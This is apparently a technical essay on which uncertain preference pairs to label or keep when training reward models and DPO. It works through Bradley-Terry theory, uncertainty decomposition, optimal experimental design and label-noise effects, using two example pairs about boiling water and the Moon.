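# Uncertain preference comparisons in RLHF and DPO: label noise or the most informative data?

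## Preference pairs and the different things called uncertainty

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a family of methods for tuning a language model on people's judgements of its answers. Developers use it when nobody can write down a rule for a good answer but people can still tell which of two answers they prefer. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes three basic steps: train a model to follow instructions, collect preferences and fit a reward model to them, then optimise the language model against the reward model's scores. Direct preference optimization (DPO), introduced by Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) in *Direct Preference Optimization*, skips the separate reward model and trains the language model on the comparisons themselves.

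Both methods use preference pairs, each consisting of a prompt and two responses, one labelled "chosen" and the other "rejected". *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a survey for statisticians, gives an example from PRISM, a dataset of people's reactions to many models. The prompt asks who the South African president is. One model answered "Jacob Zuma". Another named Cyril Ramaphosa and added that such things change. The annotator chose the second answer, and few people would disagree with that choice.

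Many pairs are harder to judge. Two responses can be equally good, or good in different ways, which makes the label nearly random. Some researchers discard such pairs as noise. Others draw on active learning, the branch of machine learning that studies which examples to have labelled, and hold that a model learns most from the comparisons it cannot yet predict. The disagreement is partly real, but it also arises because "uncertain" can refer to at least five measurable quantities, which do not identify the same pairs.

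### How a pair becomes a training signal

In the original recipe, developers sample two responses to each prompt from an instruction-tuned model, and a person picks one. Sometimes a model picks instead. *Less is More* (Deng, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) uses versions of UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset, in which a language model supplied five responses per prompt and a reward model scored them. The highest-scoring response became the chosen one and the lowest-scoring became the rejected one.

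To learn from labels, one needs an assumption about how they arise. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model. It supposes that each response y has a hidden reward r(y), and that the probability of preferring response A to response B depends only on the difference between their rewards:

P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))) = σ(r(A) − r(B))

Here σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)) is the sigmoid function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. A difference of 0 gives a probability of 0.5, a difference of 1 gives 0.73, and a difference of 3 gives 0.95. Adding the same amount to both rewards doesn't change the probability, so we can learn only differences in reward from comparisons, not absolute levels. A close pair is one whose reward difference is near zero.

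A reward model is a network that outputs a score r(y) for a single response. Training adjusts it to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. With y⁺ for the chosen response and y⁻ for the rejected one, that means minimising, on average over all pairs:

reward-model loss = −log σ(r(y⁺) − r(y⁻))

The loss is log 2, about 0.69, when the two scores are equal. It falls to 0.13 when the chosen response scores 2 points higher than the rejected one and rises to 2.13 when it scores 2 points lower.

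DPO reaches a loss of the same shape by a detour through the last step of RLHF. There the developers want a policy π (the language model in training) that earns high reward without straying far from a fixed reference model π₀, normally the same model before preference training. A coefficient β sets the price of straying:

maximise: average of r(y) − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far apart the two models' output distributions lie. The problem has an exact solution:

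π*(y) = π₀(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z

Z is a normalising sum over every possible response to the prompt, which makes it very expensive even to estimate. The trick is to solve for the reward instead:

r(y) = β log(π*(y)/π₀(y)) + β log Z

Z is the same for both responses to a prompt, so it cancels when one reward is subtracted from the other. What remains contains only probabilities that the two language models can compute. Rafailov and colleagues put that difference into the reward-model loss, with the policy in training standing in for π*:

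DPO loss = −log σ(m), where m = β log(π(y⁺)/π₀(y⁺)) − β log(π(y⁻)/π₀(y⁻))

The implicit margin m is the chosen response's reward minus the rejected response's reward, with both rewards defined by the policy π and the reference model π₀. With β = 0.1, m is 1 if training has made the chosen response about 148 times more likely than it was under the reference model and the rejected one about 148 times less likely. Before the first training step, π and π₀ are the same model, so every pair has an implicit margin of exactly zero. The measure can therefore distinguish pairs only after some model has been through preference training.

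The implicit margin m also affects how much each pair changes the model, because the gradient of the DPO loss is weighted by σ(−m). The weight is 0.5 at a margin of zero, 0.12 at a margin of 2 and 0.88 at a margin of −2. The model therefore changes most on pairs it ranks opposite to the label, and little on pairs where it already agrees. Rafailov and colleagues found that a version without this weight could make the language model degenerate. However, the weight also gives the most influence to labels that contradict the model, and some of those labels are mistakes.

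### What the dispute is about

One form of the dispute is about which already labeled pairs the model should train on. Gao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Principled Data Selection for Alignment*, argue for dropping difficult pairs because they exceed the model's capacity to learn. Qi, Xu and Jin (2025), in *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap*, would keep the pairs with the smallest implicit margins and drop nearly all the others. Deng and colleagues prefer pairs with large margins because noise is less likely to have flipped their labels.

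The other form concerns which pairs to label on a limited budget. *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?* (2026) observes that generating responses is cheap and human labels are costly. Eight responses to one prompt make 28 possible pairs, and the budget may cover labelling only one. Christiano and colleagues were already selecting queries by the variance of an ensemble in 2017, according to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023). *Random Is Hard to Beat* (2026) examines the same problem for online DPO, where the model generates new candidate pairs during training and a language model labels them.

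An answer to one form of the question may not answer the other. Someone filtering a finished dataset can look at the labels, but someone deciding which labels to buy can't, so they can't use any measure that depends on which response won. Dropping a labelled pair wastes the money spent on its label and saves some computing, whereas declining to label a pair frees the money for a different one. A buyer can also ask ten people about the same pair, while a finished dataset often holds one person's verdict and no record of how many others would have disagreed. So a pair could be worth labelling ten times and still do harm in a training set that holds only one label for it.

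### Two pairs that split the annotators

Two hypothetical pairs help distinguish the quantities. Suppose ten annotators judge each pair, must choose a winner, and split five to five both times.

In the **boiling-point pair**, the prompt asks at what temperature water boils at sea level. The two responses are "Water boils at 100 °C (212 °F) at sea level" and "At sea level, water boils at 100 °C (212 °F)." They are nearly identical, and the annotators pick one because they have to.

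In the Moon pair, the prompt asks why we always see the same side of the Moon. One response correctly says, in a single sentence, that the Moon turns once on its axis in the time it takes to go once round the Earth. The other has four good paragraphs on tidal locking and the slight wobble that lets us see a little more than half the surface, but it gives the orbital period as 29.5 days, which is the time from one full moon to the next, instead of 27.3. Five annotators prefer the longer response because they want the explanation and either forgive the error or miss it, while the other five want a short answer with no errors.

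The Moon pair is invented, but disagreements like it are common. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) classifies annotator disagreements by cause, and the causes include verbosity and errors.

The Bradley-Terry model gives both pairs a reward difference of zero, because each has a preference probability of one half. The pairs differ in feature contrast, which is the difference between the two responses in the features that determine reward. Suppose that reward is a weighted sum of features such as accuracy, depth and brevity. The features match in the boiling-point pair, so the reward difference is zero whatever the weights are. In the Moon pair the features differ a great deal, and the reward difference is zero only because the weighted differences happen to cancel. Since only the Moon pair's label depends on the weights, it is the only one that can help estimate them.

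### Ignorance and chance

A label can be hard to predict for two reasons. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019) gives the standard definitions. Aleatoric uncertainty is variability in the outcome itself. Nobody can say how a fair coin will land, however much they know about coins. Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of knowledge. The paper's example is whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means head or tail. Someone who knows no Swahili would also give even odds, but they could look it up in a dictionary and learn that it means head. In preference data, aleatoric uncertainty is variability in the labels. Collecting more labels measures this variability but does not remove it. Epistemic uncertainty is uncertainty in the model's estimate of what people prefer, which more data can reduce.

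A common way to quantify this is to compare the predictions of several models that all fit the data. The entropy of their average prediction is the total uncertainty. The average of their separate entropies is the aleatoric part, and the remainder is the epistemic part. If four models each give response A a probability of 0.5, the total is one bit, all of it aleatoric. If two of the models instead give 0.95 and two give 0.05, the average is still 0.5 and the total is still one bit. But each model's own entropy is now only about 0.29 bits, so the aleatoric part is 0.29 bits and the other 0.71 bits are epistemic. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) cautions that these figures only estimate how much uncertainty would remain after unlimited data, and that the estimates can be very inaccurate.

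The uncertainty on the boiling-point pair is aleatoric from the start, since every sensible set of weights predicts an even split. On the Moon pair, much of the uncertainty is epistemic early in training, because some candidate models give more weight to depth and others to accuracy, so their predictions differ. After a thousand labels on similar pairs, all the models should predict 0.5. *JUCAL* (2026) states that once a model has the true label distribution exactly right, no epistemic uncertainty is left, even where the labels are split.

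*RewardUQ* (2026), a comparison of methods for estimating uncertainty in reward models, explains that the Bradley-Terry model treats the reward function as fixed and only the label as random. The Moon pair fits this assumption poorly because its annotators have firm and opposite tastes, which the model can only represent as one undecided person.

The boundary between the two kinds of uncertainty also depends on what one is allowed to change. *Subjective Risk Decomposition* (2026) argues that uncertainty is reducible only with respect to a stated resource. If the dataset recorded who was judging (a hurried commuter, say, or an astronomy student), part of the Moon pair's even split would become predictable, though it looked like chance without that information. Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, constructs a case of ignorance that no amount of the same data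 can reduce. All the training labels are coin flips that carry no information about a hidden fact, while the prediction of interest depends entirely on that fact. One observation of the right kind would remove the uncertainty. A developer who collected labels only on near-duplicates would be in the same position with the Moon pair.

### Five quantities that go by the name of uncertainty or difficulty

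**A small explicit margin.** The explicit margin is the difference between the scores that an outside judge or reward model gives the two responses. Huang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Larger or Smaller Reward Margins to Select Preferences for Alignment?*, write it as |r(y⁺) − r(y⁻)|. The margin depends on the judge as well as the pair. Deng and colleagues took pairs that one strong reward model had picked for their wide margins and scored them with a second reward model of similar quality, and some came out ambiguous.

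**A small implicit margin.** The implicit margin is the m in the DPO loss, and researchers differ on whether its sign counts. Huang and colleagues take the absolute value, so a small margin means that the model scores the two responses almost equally. Qi and colleagues keep the sign and rank pairs from the lowest margin up, so pairs where the model's ranking contradicts the label come before pairs with a margin near zero. (Their argument that small margins give the strongest gradients assumes that the margin is zero or above.) They compute m with a model that has already been through preference training, usually not the one they go on to train.

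On UltraFeedback, Deng and colleagues found only a weak correlation between explicit and implicit margins. Some pairs with a large positive implicit margin had a strongly negative external score. Implicit margins from a 1-billion and a 3-billion-parameter model, however, agreed closely. Even where the explicit and implicit margins agree, the selection rules built on them can conflict, because one common rule keeps pairs with large explicit margins and another keeps pairs with small implicit ones. Huang and colleagues show a real pair with two large margins, which only the explicit rule keeps, and another with two small margins, which only the implicit rule keeps.

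**A high validation loss.** Gao and colleagues split the dataset randomly in half, train a DPO model on each half, and compute each pair's loss under the model that did not train on it. They do this three times and average each pair's three losses. A pair counts as difficult if its average loss is above a chosen quantile.

This loss is −log σ(m), the DPO loss again, and it falls as m rises. So, apart from the averaging, ranking pairs from high to low validation loss is the same as ranking them from low to high signed implicit margin, provided the same model computes both. Gao and colleagues discard one end of that ranking, while Qi and colleagues train only on that end. Their definitions differ mainly in which model computes m. The two papers therefore give conflicting advice, even though one is framed around difficulty and the other around informative boundary cases.

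**Disagreement among an ensemble of reward models** is the spread in scores across several trained reward models, or across several output heads on one network. *RewardUQ* uses the standard deviation across heads. This is the only one of the five that is meant to measure epistemic uncertainty, but Young proves that in some training regimes the spread reflects only the training procedure.

The heads can also disagree about each response's score while agreeing on the difference between the two. Suppose the three heads give the first boiling-point response scores of 1, 3 and 5, and each head gives the second response the same score it gave the first. *RewardUQ* would report wide bounds on the preference probability for this pair, because it builds them from the separate spreads of the two responses' scores. The spread in the score difference would be zero.

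**Disagreement among annotators** is a property of people, so measuring it takes several labels per pair but no trained model. Zhang and colleagues used two datasets with three to five annotators per pair. They counted preferences as diverging when annotators disagreed about which response was better, and left out pairs on which everyone reported a tie or only a slight preference. By that count, preferences diverged on about 39% of pairs in one dataset and 24% in the other. Reward-model training normally reduces the votes to a majority label first, which discards the information about disagreement.

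The two example pairs score as follows.

| Quantity | Boiling-point pair | Moon pair |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit margin | Near zero | Small or large, in either direction, depending on how the judge weighs depth against accuracy |
| Implicit margin | Near zero | Small or large, in either direction, depending on what the policy has learned |
| Validation loss | About 0.69 with either label | Low with one label and high with the other, unless the model is undecided |
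| Ensemble disagreement about the difference | Near zero | Large while labels on such pairs are few, small once they are plentiful |
| Annotator disagreement | Five to five in a forced choice, mostly ties if the form allows them | Five to five, with firm preferences on both sides |

A reward model that had learned the even split on the Moon pair would give it an explicit margin of zero, but real reward models tend not to. Zhang and colleagues found that standard reward models gave similar reward differences on diverging pairs and on pairs where annotators agreed, so a model will often score one response in the Moon pair clearly above the other.

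The validation loss of the Moon pair is the oddest entry because it depends on whose vote the dataset holds. Suppose the held-out models favour the long answer by a margin of 2. If the recorded vote is for the long answer, the loss is 0.13 and the pair counts as easy, but if it is for the short one, the loss is 2.13 and the same pair counts as very difficult. The boiling-point pair can never score that high, because a model with no preference has a loss of 0.69 whichever answer is labelled as preferred.

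So a filter for high validation loss catches Moon pairs with the unlucky label first, while a filter for small absolute margins catches boiling-point pairs. The choice of rule matters in the same way when buying labels. A rule that selects pairs with predicted probabilities near one half will spend money on near-duplicates. A rule based on ensemble disagreement about the difference would skip those and choose the Moon pair, at least until the ensemble has enough labels to agree.

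## Theory: how much a close comparison can teach

Fisher information measures how precisely an observation lets us estimate unknown parameters. Calculating it for a preference label under the Bradley-Terry model partly supports choosing close pairs, and also shows why labeling near-duplicates wastes money.

### The information in one label

Suppose that reward is a weighted sum of features, r(y) = w·φ(y), where φ(y) lists the features of response y and w lists their weights. In a real reward model, φ(y) could be the numbers that the network computes just before its final layer. For LLaMA 7B, an older open model, there are 4,096 of them, according to Liu, Shi and Sun. Write x = φ(A) − φ(B) for the feature contrast of a pair. The Bradley-Terry model then gives

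p = P(A preferred to B) = σ(w·x)

which is ordinary logistic regression on feature contrasts.

Let a be 1 if the annotator picks A and 0 if the annotator picks B. The log-probability of the label is a log p + (1 − a) log(1 − p), and its derivative with respect to w simplifies to (a − p)x. The derivative averages zero at the true weights. Its average outer product is the Fisher information:

information = E[(a − p)²] x xᵀ = p(1 − p) x xᵀ

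Here x xᵀ is the matrix whose entry in row i and column j is the product of the i-th and j-th contrasts. Information from separate labels adds up, and with many labels the inverse of the total approximates the covariance matrix of the estimated weights, so doubling the information halves the variance.

The factor p(1 − p) is the variance of the label. It equals 0.25 when p is 0.5, 0.09 when p is 0.9 and 0.0099 when p is 0.99. With the feature contrast held fixed, one label on an even pair gives as much information as nearly three labels on a 90% pair or about 25 on a 99% pair. Shen, Sun and Ton (2025), in *Reviving The Classics*, compare a lopsided pair to a chess match between a world champion and a beginner, from which we learn little about how good either player is.

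### Why the closest pair is not always the best one

That argument holds the contrast fixed, but the contrast also affects p. With a single feature of weight 1.1, a pair with a contrast of 0.1 has p = 0.53 and carries 0.0025 units of information. A pair with a contrast of 2 has p = 0.90 and carries 0.36 units, about 144 times as much, even though its label has much less variance. The boiling-point pair carries almost no information because its contrast is practically zero.

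The Moon pair is different. Keep only two of its features, and say that the long response has 3 more units of depth and 2 fewer of accuracy, so x = (3, −2). If annotators split evenly, then 3 × (weight of depth) = 2 × (weight of accuracy). We have learned an exchange rate: three units of depth make up for two of accuracy. The information matrix is

0.25 × [[9, −6], [−6, 4]]

and it has a blind spot. Doubling both weights leaves the predicted probability at one half, so no number of labels on this pair can reveal how large the weights are, only their ratio.

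The size also matters because it determines how reliably annotators pick the better response when one is clearly better. In RLHF, the size and β together determine how far the best policy moves from the reference model.

Suppose we already know the ratios and want only the overall scale, s. Write w = s·v, where v is known. The reward difference is u = s(v·x), and the information about s is

(v·x)² p(1 − p) = u² p(1 − p) / s²

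The most useful pair for learning the scale is the one that maximises u²p(1 − p). Setting the derivative of this expression's logarithm to zero gives u·tanh(u/2) = 2, so u is about 2.4 and p is about 0.92. In such a pair, the better response wins about 92% of the time.

| Reward difference u | Probability p | Label variance p(1 − p) | Information about scale, u²p(1 − p) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0 |
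| 1.0 | 0.73 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 2.2 | 0.90 | 0.09 | 0.43 |
| 2.4 | 0.92 | 0.08 | 0.44 |
| 4.6 | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.21 |

For this purpose even a 99% pair is slightly better than a 73% pair, and an exact tie is useless.

### Choosing a set of pairs

A developer buys many labels at once, and two informative pairs may provide the same information. D-optimal design, a method from classical statistics, accounts for this overlap by choosing the set of pairs whose total information matrix has the largest determinant. A larger determinant means that a smaller volume of weights remains plausible after the labels arrive.

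Suppose there are two unknown weights and money for two labels. If both labels go to even pairs with contrast (1, 0), the determinant is zero, because neither label gives any information about the second weight. Replacing one of these pairs with a pair that has contrast (0, 1) and p = 0.9 raises the determinant to 0.25 × 0.09 = 0.0225. A lopsided pair in a new direction is therefore a better choice here than a second even pair in the same direction.

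How close the pairs should be depends on how many weights we need to learn. A designer can set every feature but one to a high or low level in a balanced pattern, then use the last feature to make every pair's reward difference u in one direction or the other. With k weights, the determinant is proportional to u²[p(1 − p)]ᵏ, where p is the winning probability, and is largest when u·tanh(u/2) = 2/k. The best winning probability is 92% for one weight, 82% for two, 66% for ten and 55% for a hundred. *Optimal Design for Multinomial Choice Experiments* (Kanninen, 2002) derives D-optimal designs for market research in which one attribute likewise adjusts the response probabilities.

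I think this is the best theoretical case for close pairs, since reward models have thousands of weights. But it depends on the two responses differing widely in the other features while the last feature offsets those differences. Someone choosing among sampled responses can't adjust a single feature, so they have to find pairs in which large differences happen to cancel. A search for small reward differences will also return every near-duplicate in the pool.

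Shen and colleagues apply D-optimal design to the last layer of a neural reward model. They treat the features as fixed and, because the true p is unknown, estimate it with the current model, which can be badly wrong early in training. Liu, Shi and Sun caution that the method relies on a local approximation to the reward model, and that researchers have not fully studied how accurate it is for deep networks.

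### Expected information gain

Fisher information describes what a label would teach if the weights were close to one particular estimate. A Bayesian learner instead keeps many candidate models, weighted by how well they fit the data so far, and can ask how much a new label should narrow them down. Houlsby, Huszár and colleagues (2011), in *Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning*, turned this into an acquisition rule called BALD, for Bayesian active learning by disagreement. Its score is

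expected information gain = H(average prediction) − average of H(each model's prediction)

where H is entropy. The first term, the predictive entropy, is the total uncertainty from the previous section, and the second is its aleatoric part, so the score is the epistemic remainder.

In the example given there, the information gain is 0 when every model assigns a probability of 0.5 and about 0.71 bits when half assign 0.95 and half assign 0.05, although the predictive entropy is one bit in both cases.

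We can check the result by using Bayes' rule to update the odds on the models. When their predictions differ, the learner starts with even odds between two groups of models, which is one bit of uncertainty. If A wins, the probability of the group that favoured A rises to 95%, leaving 0.29 bits of uncertainty, and the reverse happens if B wins. When every model gives A a probability of 0.5, neither outcome changes the odds on any of them.

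The gain can also be higher on a pair that is not close. Suppose half the models give A a 0.99 probability of winning and half give it 0.6. A is the likely winner under every model, but the gain from a label is still 0.21 bits. If half the models give A 0.55 and half give it 0.45, the average is 0.5 and the gain is only 0.007 bits.

Uncertainty sampling by entropy alone leaves out the second term. Houlsby and colleagues trace this shortcut to regression problems in which every measurement is equally noisy, so the second term is constant and dropping it does not affect the ranking. Preference labels are noisier on some pairs than on others, so dropping the term changes which pairs rank highest. A learner that maximises entropy can keep querying pairs near the decision boundary long after the models all predict roughly even odds for them.

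Houlsby and colleagues model the reward difference between two items directly, which turns preference learning into classification of pairs. This avoids the problem described earlier, where reward models disagree about both scores but agree about the difference. BALD is also closely related to D-optimal design. If the plausible weights follow a Gaussian distribution, the distribution's entropy falls as the log determinant of the information matrix rises, so Shen and colleagues can treat a D-optimal rule that includes past data as a relative of BALD.

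BALD values all information about the model equally, even information that nobody will use. Bickford Smith, Kirsch and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Oriented Bayesian Active Learning*, give the example of an unknown curve that we want to predict only between 0 and 1. If the learner keeps taking measurements further from that interval, the information it gains about the curve grows without limit, while the information it gains about the predictions we want shrinks to zero. They also found that BALD became less accurate as the pool of candidates grew, because a larger pool contains more obscure inputs. A pool of sampled responses could have the same problem if it contained garbled answers that no sensible policy would write but that reward models disagree about wildly.

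*Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* (Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues, 2026) makes the distinction precise. For a Bayesian model, the BALD score of an input equals the expected excess log loss on that input, compared with a predictor that uses the true label probabilities. The ideal score for choosing which input to label is how much the new label would reduce error across all inputs after the model is retrained on it. A large error on one pair is therefore a reason to label it only if training on that label would reduce error on the pairs that matter.

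### From learning the reward to improving the policy

Preference training is meant to produce a better language model, so we can ask directly which labels improve the policy most. *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?* answers this for DPO when someone must choose all the pairs before seeing any labels. The goal is to minimise the optimality gap, or how far the trained policy falls short of the best possible policy on the RLHF objective (reward minus a penalty for moving away from the reference model).

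The result rests on several assumptions:

- Labels follow the Bradley-Terry model, and the family of policies in training contains the optimal policy exactly. Statisticians call the latter condition realizability.
- The policies are softmax models whose scores are smooth and bounded.
- For every direction in weight space that comparisons could reveal, each prompt has two candidate responses that differ in that direction, and the labelled pairs together cover all these directions.
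- With unlimited data, the DPO loss has a single minimum.

For a linear model, let S be the average of x xᵀ over the pairs chosen for labelling, and let C be the covariance of the features across the responses that the optimal policy would write. Once the number of labels n is large enough, the gap is with high probability at most a constant times

(1/n) · tr(C S⁻¹)

where tr is the trace, the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. The paper also proves a lower bound of the same form, averaged over a prior on the true parameters, which applies to any method of estimating the policy from the labels. So no cleverer training method can escape the dependence on which pairs were in the dataset.

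An example shows how this differs from D-optimal design. Suppose the policy's responses have a variance of 4 in depth and 0.25 in accuracy. Each label can go to a pair that differs by one unit in depth or a pair that differs by one unit in accuracy. If a fraction q of the labels goes to depth, the trace is 4/q + 0.25/(1 − q). Ignoring label variance, D-optimal design would divide the labels equally, for a trace of 8.5. The best division puts 80% on depth, for a trace of 6.25. The equal division needs 36% more labels to reach the same bound because it uses too many on the accuracy weight, which hardly affects what the policy does.

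The matrix S does not contain p(1 − p), so this criterion does not depend on how close a pair is. The boundedness assumption keeps every preference probability away from 0 and 1, and the constants in the bounds can absorb the remaining variation. Those constants may hide large differences, since an even pair has 25 times the label variance of a 99% pair. The criterion does depend on feature contrast. If a prompt's candidates are all near-duplicates, some directions stay unknown however many labels one collects.

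The true parameters are unknown when the design has to be chosen. The paper proves that a design based on the reference model comes close to the ideal one if the optimal policy is near enough to the reference. The method can therefore be used before any labels are collected, but it assumes that preference training won't change the model too much.

Du, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Design for Active Preference Learning with Biased LLM Judges*, also weight information by its effect on the policy, but they keep the label variance, p(1 − p). They want the exact size of the leading error term, not just its order of magnitude, so they cannot absorb the variance into an unspecified constant. If two pairs have the same contrast, their criterion assigns more information to the closer one, as the original formula does.

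### Getting every pair the right way round

Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, reach a conclusion much more favourable to close pairs because they set a different goal. They want a reward model that, with high probability, correctly ranks every pair in a fixed collection, using as few labels as possible. They assume that a linear model generates the labels and that no pair is an exact tie.

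D-optimal design reduces the overall uncertainty about the weights, while G-optimal design shrinks the widest confidence interval around any pair's reward difference. Zhao and Jun point out that width alone is the wrong target. A wide interval from 1 to 5 already shows which response is better, but a narrow one from −0.2 to 0.3 doesn't. Their design minimises the largest ratio of a pair's variance to its squared reward difference, so the pairs nearest a tie must be estimated most precisely.

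They also give a simpler greedy rule, which labels the pair with the largest value of

(half-width of the confidence interval) − |estimated reward difference|

The paper shows how many labels the greedy rule can save using an example with d pairs that have nothing in common, so a label on one gives no information about the others. All the reward differences are 1 except for one, which is a small number ε. Leaving out logarithmic factors, a G-optimal rule needs on the order of d/ε² labels because it estimates every pair with the precision that only the hardest one needs. The greedy rule needs on the order of d + 1/ε². With 100 pairs and ε = 0.1, that is 10,000 labels compared with 200, before constants.

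Zhao and Jun prove an upper bound on the number of labels their more elaborate algorithm needs. The bound's leading term matches a lower bound for any method with the same guarantee, up to a factor that depends on the most lopsided pair. The factor is about 1.4 if no pair splits more unevenly than 90 to 10, and about 13 if some split 99 to 1.

None of this means that the boiling-point pair is worth labelling just because it is hard to rank. As two responses become more alike, the interval and the estimated difference shrink together, so the greedy score goes to zero. The more elaborate design can also rank a near-duplicate pair without labelling it, by labelling pairs that differ more in the same direction.

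Ranking every pair correctly may not be the right goal. When two responses differ in reward by 0.1, 52.5% of labels favour the better one, and it takes about 1,500 labels to show, at the usual 95% confidence level, that this is a majority. Choosing the worse response loses only 0.1 units of reward. A mistake on a pair with a difference of 2 loses twenty times as much, yet the goal of perfect ranking counts the two mistakes equally. Zhao and Jun reply that a reward model should do more than identify the best response, since it may also have to tell the second-best from the third. They leave open how the reward model's accuracy affects the language model trained with it. Until someone settles that, their theorems give a stronger reason to buy labels on close pairs when the goal is correct rankings than when it is a good policy.

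### What fails when the reward model is wrong

All of these results depend on the assumption that some setting of the weights correctly describes people's preferences. If so, any selection of pairs that covers all the directions eventually leads to the same weights, and a good selection gets there sooner. If no setting is correct, the final weights depend on which pairs are selected.

Suppose the first extra paragraph adds 1 to an answer's reward and further paragraphs add nothing, so that one or more extra paragraphs beat none 73% of the time. The model, however, assumes that every paragraph adds the same amount. If we label only pairs that compare no extra paragraphs with one, the model learns a weight of 1 per paragraph and predicts that three extra paragraphs will beat none 95% of the time. If we label only pairs that compare none with three, it learns a weight of one third and predicts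 that a single extra paragraph will beat none 58% of the time. Each model fits its own kind of pair perfectly, and more labels of that kind would make us more confident in its wrong prediction about the other kind.

Disagreement between people causes a similar error. The model represents the Moon pair's divided annotators as one undecided person, so fitting it produces an exchange rate between depth and accuracy that perhaps none of them holds. The formula still rates the label as highly informative, because the variance is at its maximum and the contrast is large.

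Some preferences fit no reward function. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) constructs a prompt with four responses in two groups, where the log-odds of the true preferences favour one group on balance, yet the best-fitting Bradley-Terry reward gives that group the lower average score. This error remains even with unlimited data, so reducing variance cannot remove it.

Du and colleagues show that labels from a language model bring a further difficulty. A judge might overrate long answers to science questions and underrate long answers to personal ones. These errors may cancel over the whole pool, but if the acquisition rule picks mostly science questions, they no longer cancel and the learned reward shifts towards length. Du and colleagues therefore estimate the judge's bias along with people's preferences, and discount any information that could reflect either. The method depends on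 how well they describe the bias, and they prove that errors in that description can make the selection worse than the one it was meant to replace.

Choosing which pairs to compare can still help when the model is somewhat wrong. In simulations with a misspecified model, *Policy Learning via Active Preference Collection with Applications to AI Prompt Routing* (2026) found that adaptive sampling kept its advantage over uniform sampling when both used the same estimator. But three existing rules that select pairs by informativeness, including one that maximises entropy, consistently did poorly in the discrete settings when paired with a Bradley-Terry model.

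## Theory: how close comparisons can do harm

Most of the calculations above assume that each label is sampled from the Bradley-Terry model. Researchers who favor discarding close pairs point to three problems: judges make mistakes, DPO can give a mistaken label a large gradient, and training on two similar responses can make both less likely. These problems don't all apply to the same pairs.

### How errors flip labels

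Suppose a judge measures the reward difference between two responses with an error of +1 or −1, equally often, and picks the response that scores higher. If the real difference is 0.5, the judge measures 1.5 or −0.5 and picks the worse response half the time, so the label carries no information about which response is better. If the real difference is 3, the same errors give measurements of 4 or 2, and the judge always picks the better response.

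The contrast is much weaker for a Bradley-Terry annotator, who sometimes picks the worse response even without measurement errors. At a difference of 0.5, this annotator picks the worse response 38% of the time without the errors and 40% with them. At a difference of 3, the rates are 5% and 7%. The errors add about two percentage points in both cases, so nearly all the wrong labels on the close pair would occur without them.

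### Shrinkage and inflation

Deng and colleagues give the most explicit theory of what such errors do to a trained model. They use the linear reward model from the previous section, with true weights w*, and add the judge's error ζ to the reward difference before the sigmoid. Order each pair so that the better response comes first, with feature contrast x. The better response then wins with probability σ(w*·x + ζ). Training looks for the weights w with the lowest average loss, and at that minimum

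average of σ(w·x) x = average of σ(w*·x + ζ) x

The true weights, w = w*, solve the equation only when there are no errors. The sigmoid flattens out above zero, so an error of −1 lowers the winning probability by more than an error of +1 raises it. At a real difference of 3, the probability is 0.953 without errors, but equally likely errors of +1 and −1 bring it down to 0.931, the average of σ(4) and σ(2). A model with the true weights would therefore predict too many wins for the better response, and it can lower its loss by scaling its weights down. Deng and colleagues call this parameter shrinkage. As the errors grow very large, the labels approach coin flips, which weights of zero fit well.

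The proof assumes that errors are small compared with the margin, which excludes the closest pairs. If the errors are symmetric around zero, the conclusion holds for those pairs too. Suppose the reward in our example depends on a single weight whose true value is 1. Estimating the weight from labels on pairs with a difference of 0.5 would give 0.79, and using pairs with a difference of 3 would give 0.87. Dropping the close pairs therefore removes less than half of the shrinkage.

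Deng and colleagues argue that selecting pairs with large margins can offset the shrinkage by pushing the weights up. The sigmoid is nearly flat at large margins, so errors there seldom reverse a preference. Selecting on the measured difference, w*·x + ζ, also favours pairs on which the error happened to be positive. Labels on those pairs look more decisive than the real rewards justify, so the fitted weights grow. Deng and colleagues call this parameter inflation.

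Two opposite biases cancel only if they are the same size, and the derivation doesn't guarantee that they are. Suppose every pair has a real difference of 1 and the errors are again +1 or −1. Training on all the labels gives a fitted difference of 0.80. If we keep only the pairs with a measured difference above 1, all of them have a positive error, and the fitted difference becomes 2. Selection has replaced an underestimate of 0.2 with an overestimate of 1. We could get the right answer by also keeping about 65% of the pairs with a negative error, but to calculate that percentage we would need to know both the size of the errors and the real difference.

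Deng and colleagues do not derive a threshold at which the biases cancel, but they warn that inflation can grow without limit. If some set of weights ranks every retained pair correctly, scaling those weights up always lowers the loss, so training needs regularisation or early stopping.

If all reward differences shrink by the same factor, developers can also restore the intended policy by lowering β by that factor, which is simpler than discarding data because they tune β anyway. So the derivation shows that judging errors distort the fit, but not that discarding data is the way to fix it.

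### An error formula that favours large margins

Lin, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Data with High and Consistent Preference Difference Are Better for Reward Model*, reach similar advice by another route. They compare the loss computed from one recorded label with the loss one would compute from the true preference probability p. If the label favours the response with the higher reward, and the reward difference is u, the two losses differ by (1 − p)u. They average the square of this gap over the dataset and rewrite it as a product:

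[variance of p + (average of p − 1)²] × average of u²

The first factor is small when p is high and varies little, so they conclude that large, consistent differences are best. But the product is valid only if p and u are unrelated, and in the Bradley-Terry model u determines p, since p = σ(u). For each pair, the squared gap (1 − p)²u² peaks when u is about 1.3 and the better response wins 78% of the time, then falls as u grows. It is zero at a tie, so by this measure the closest pairs are among the safest.

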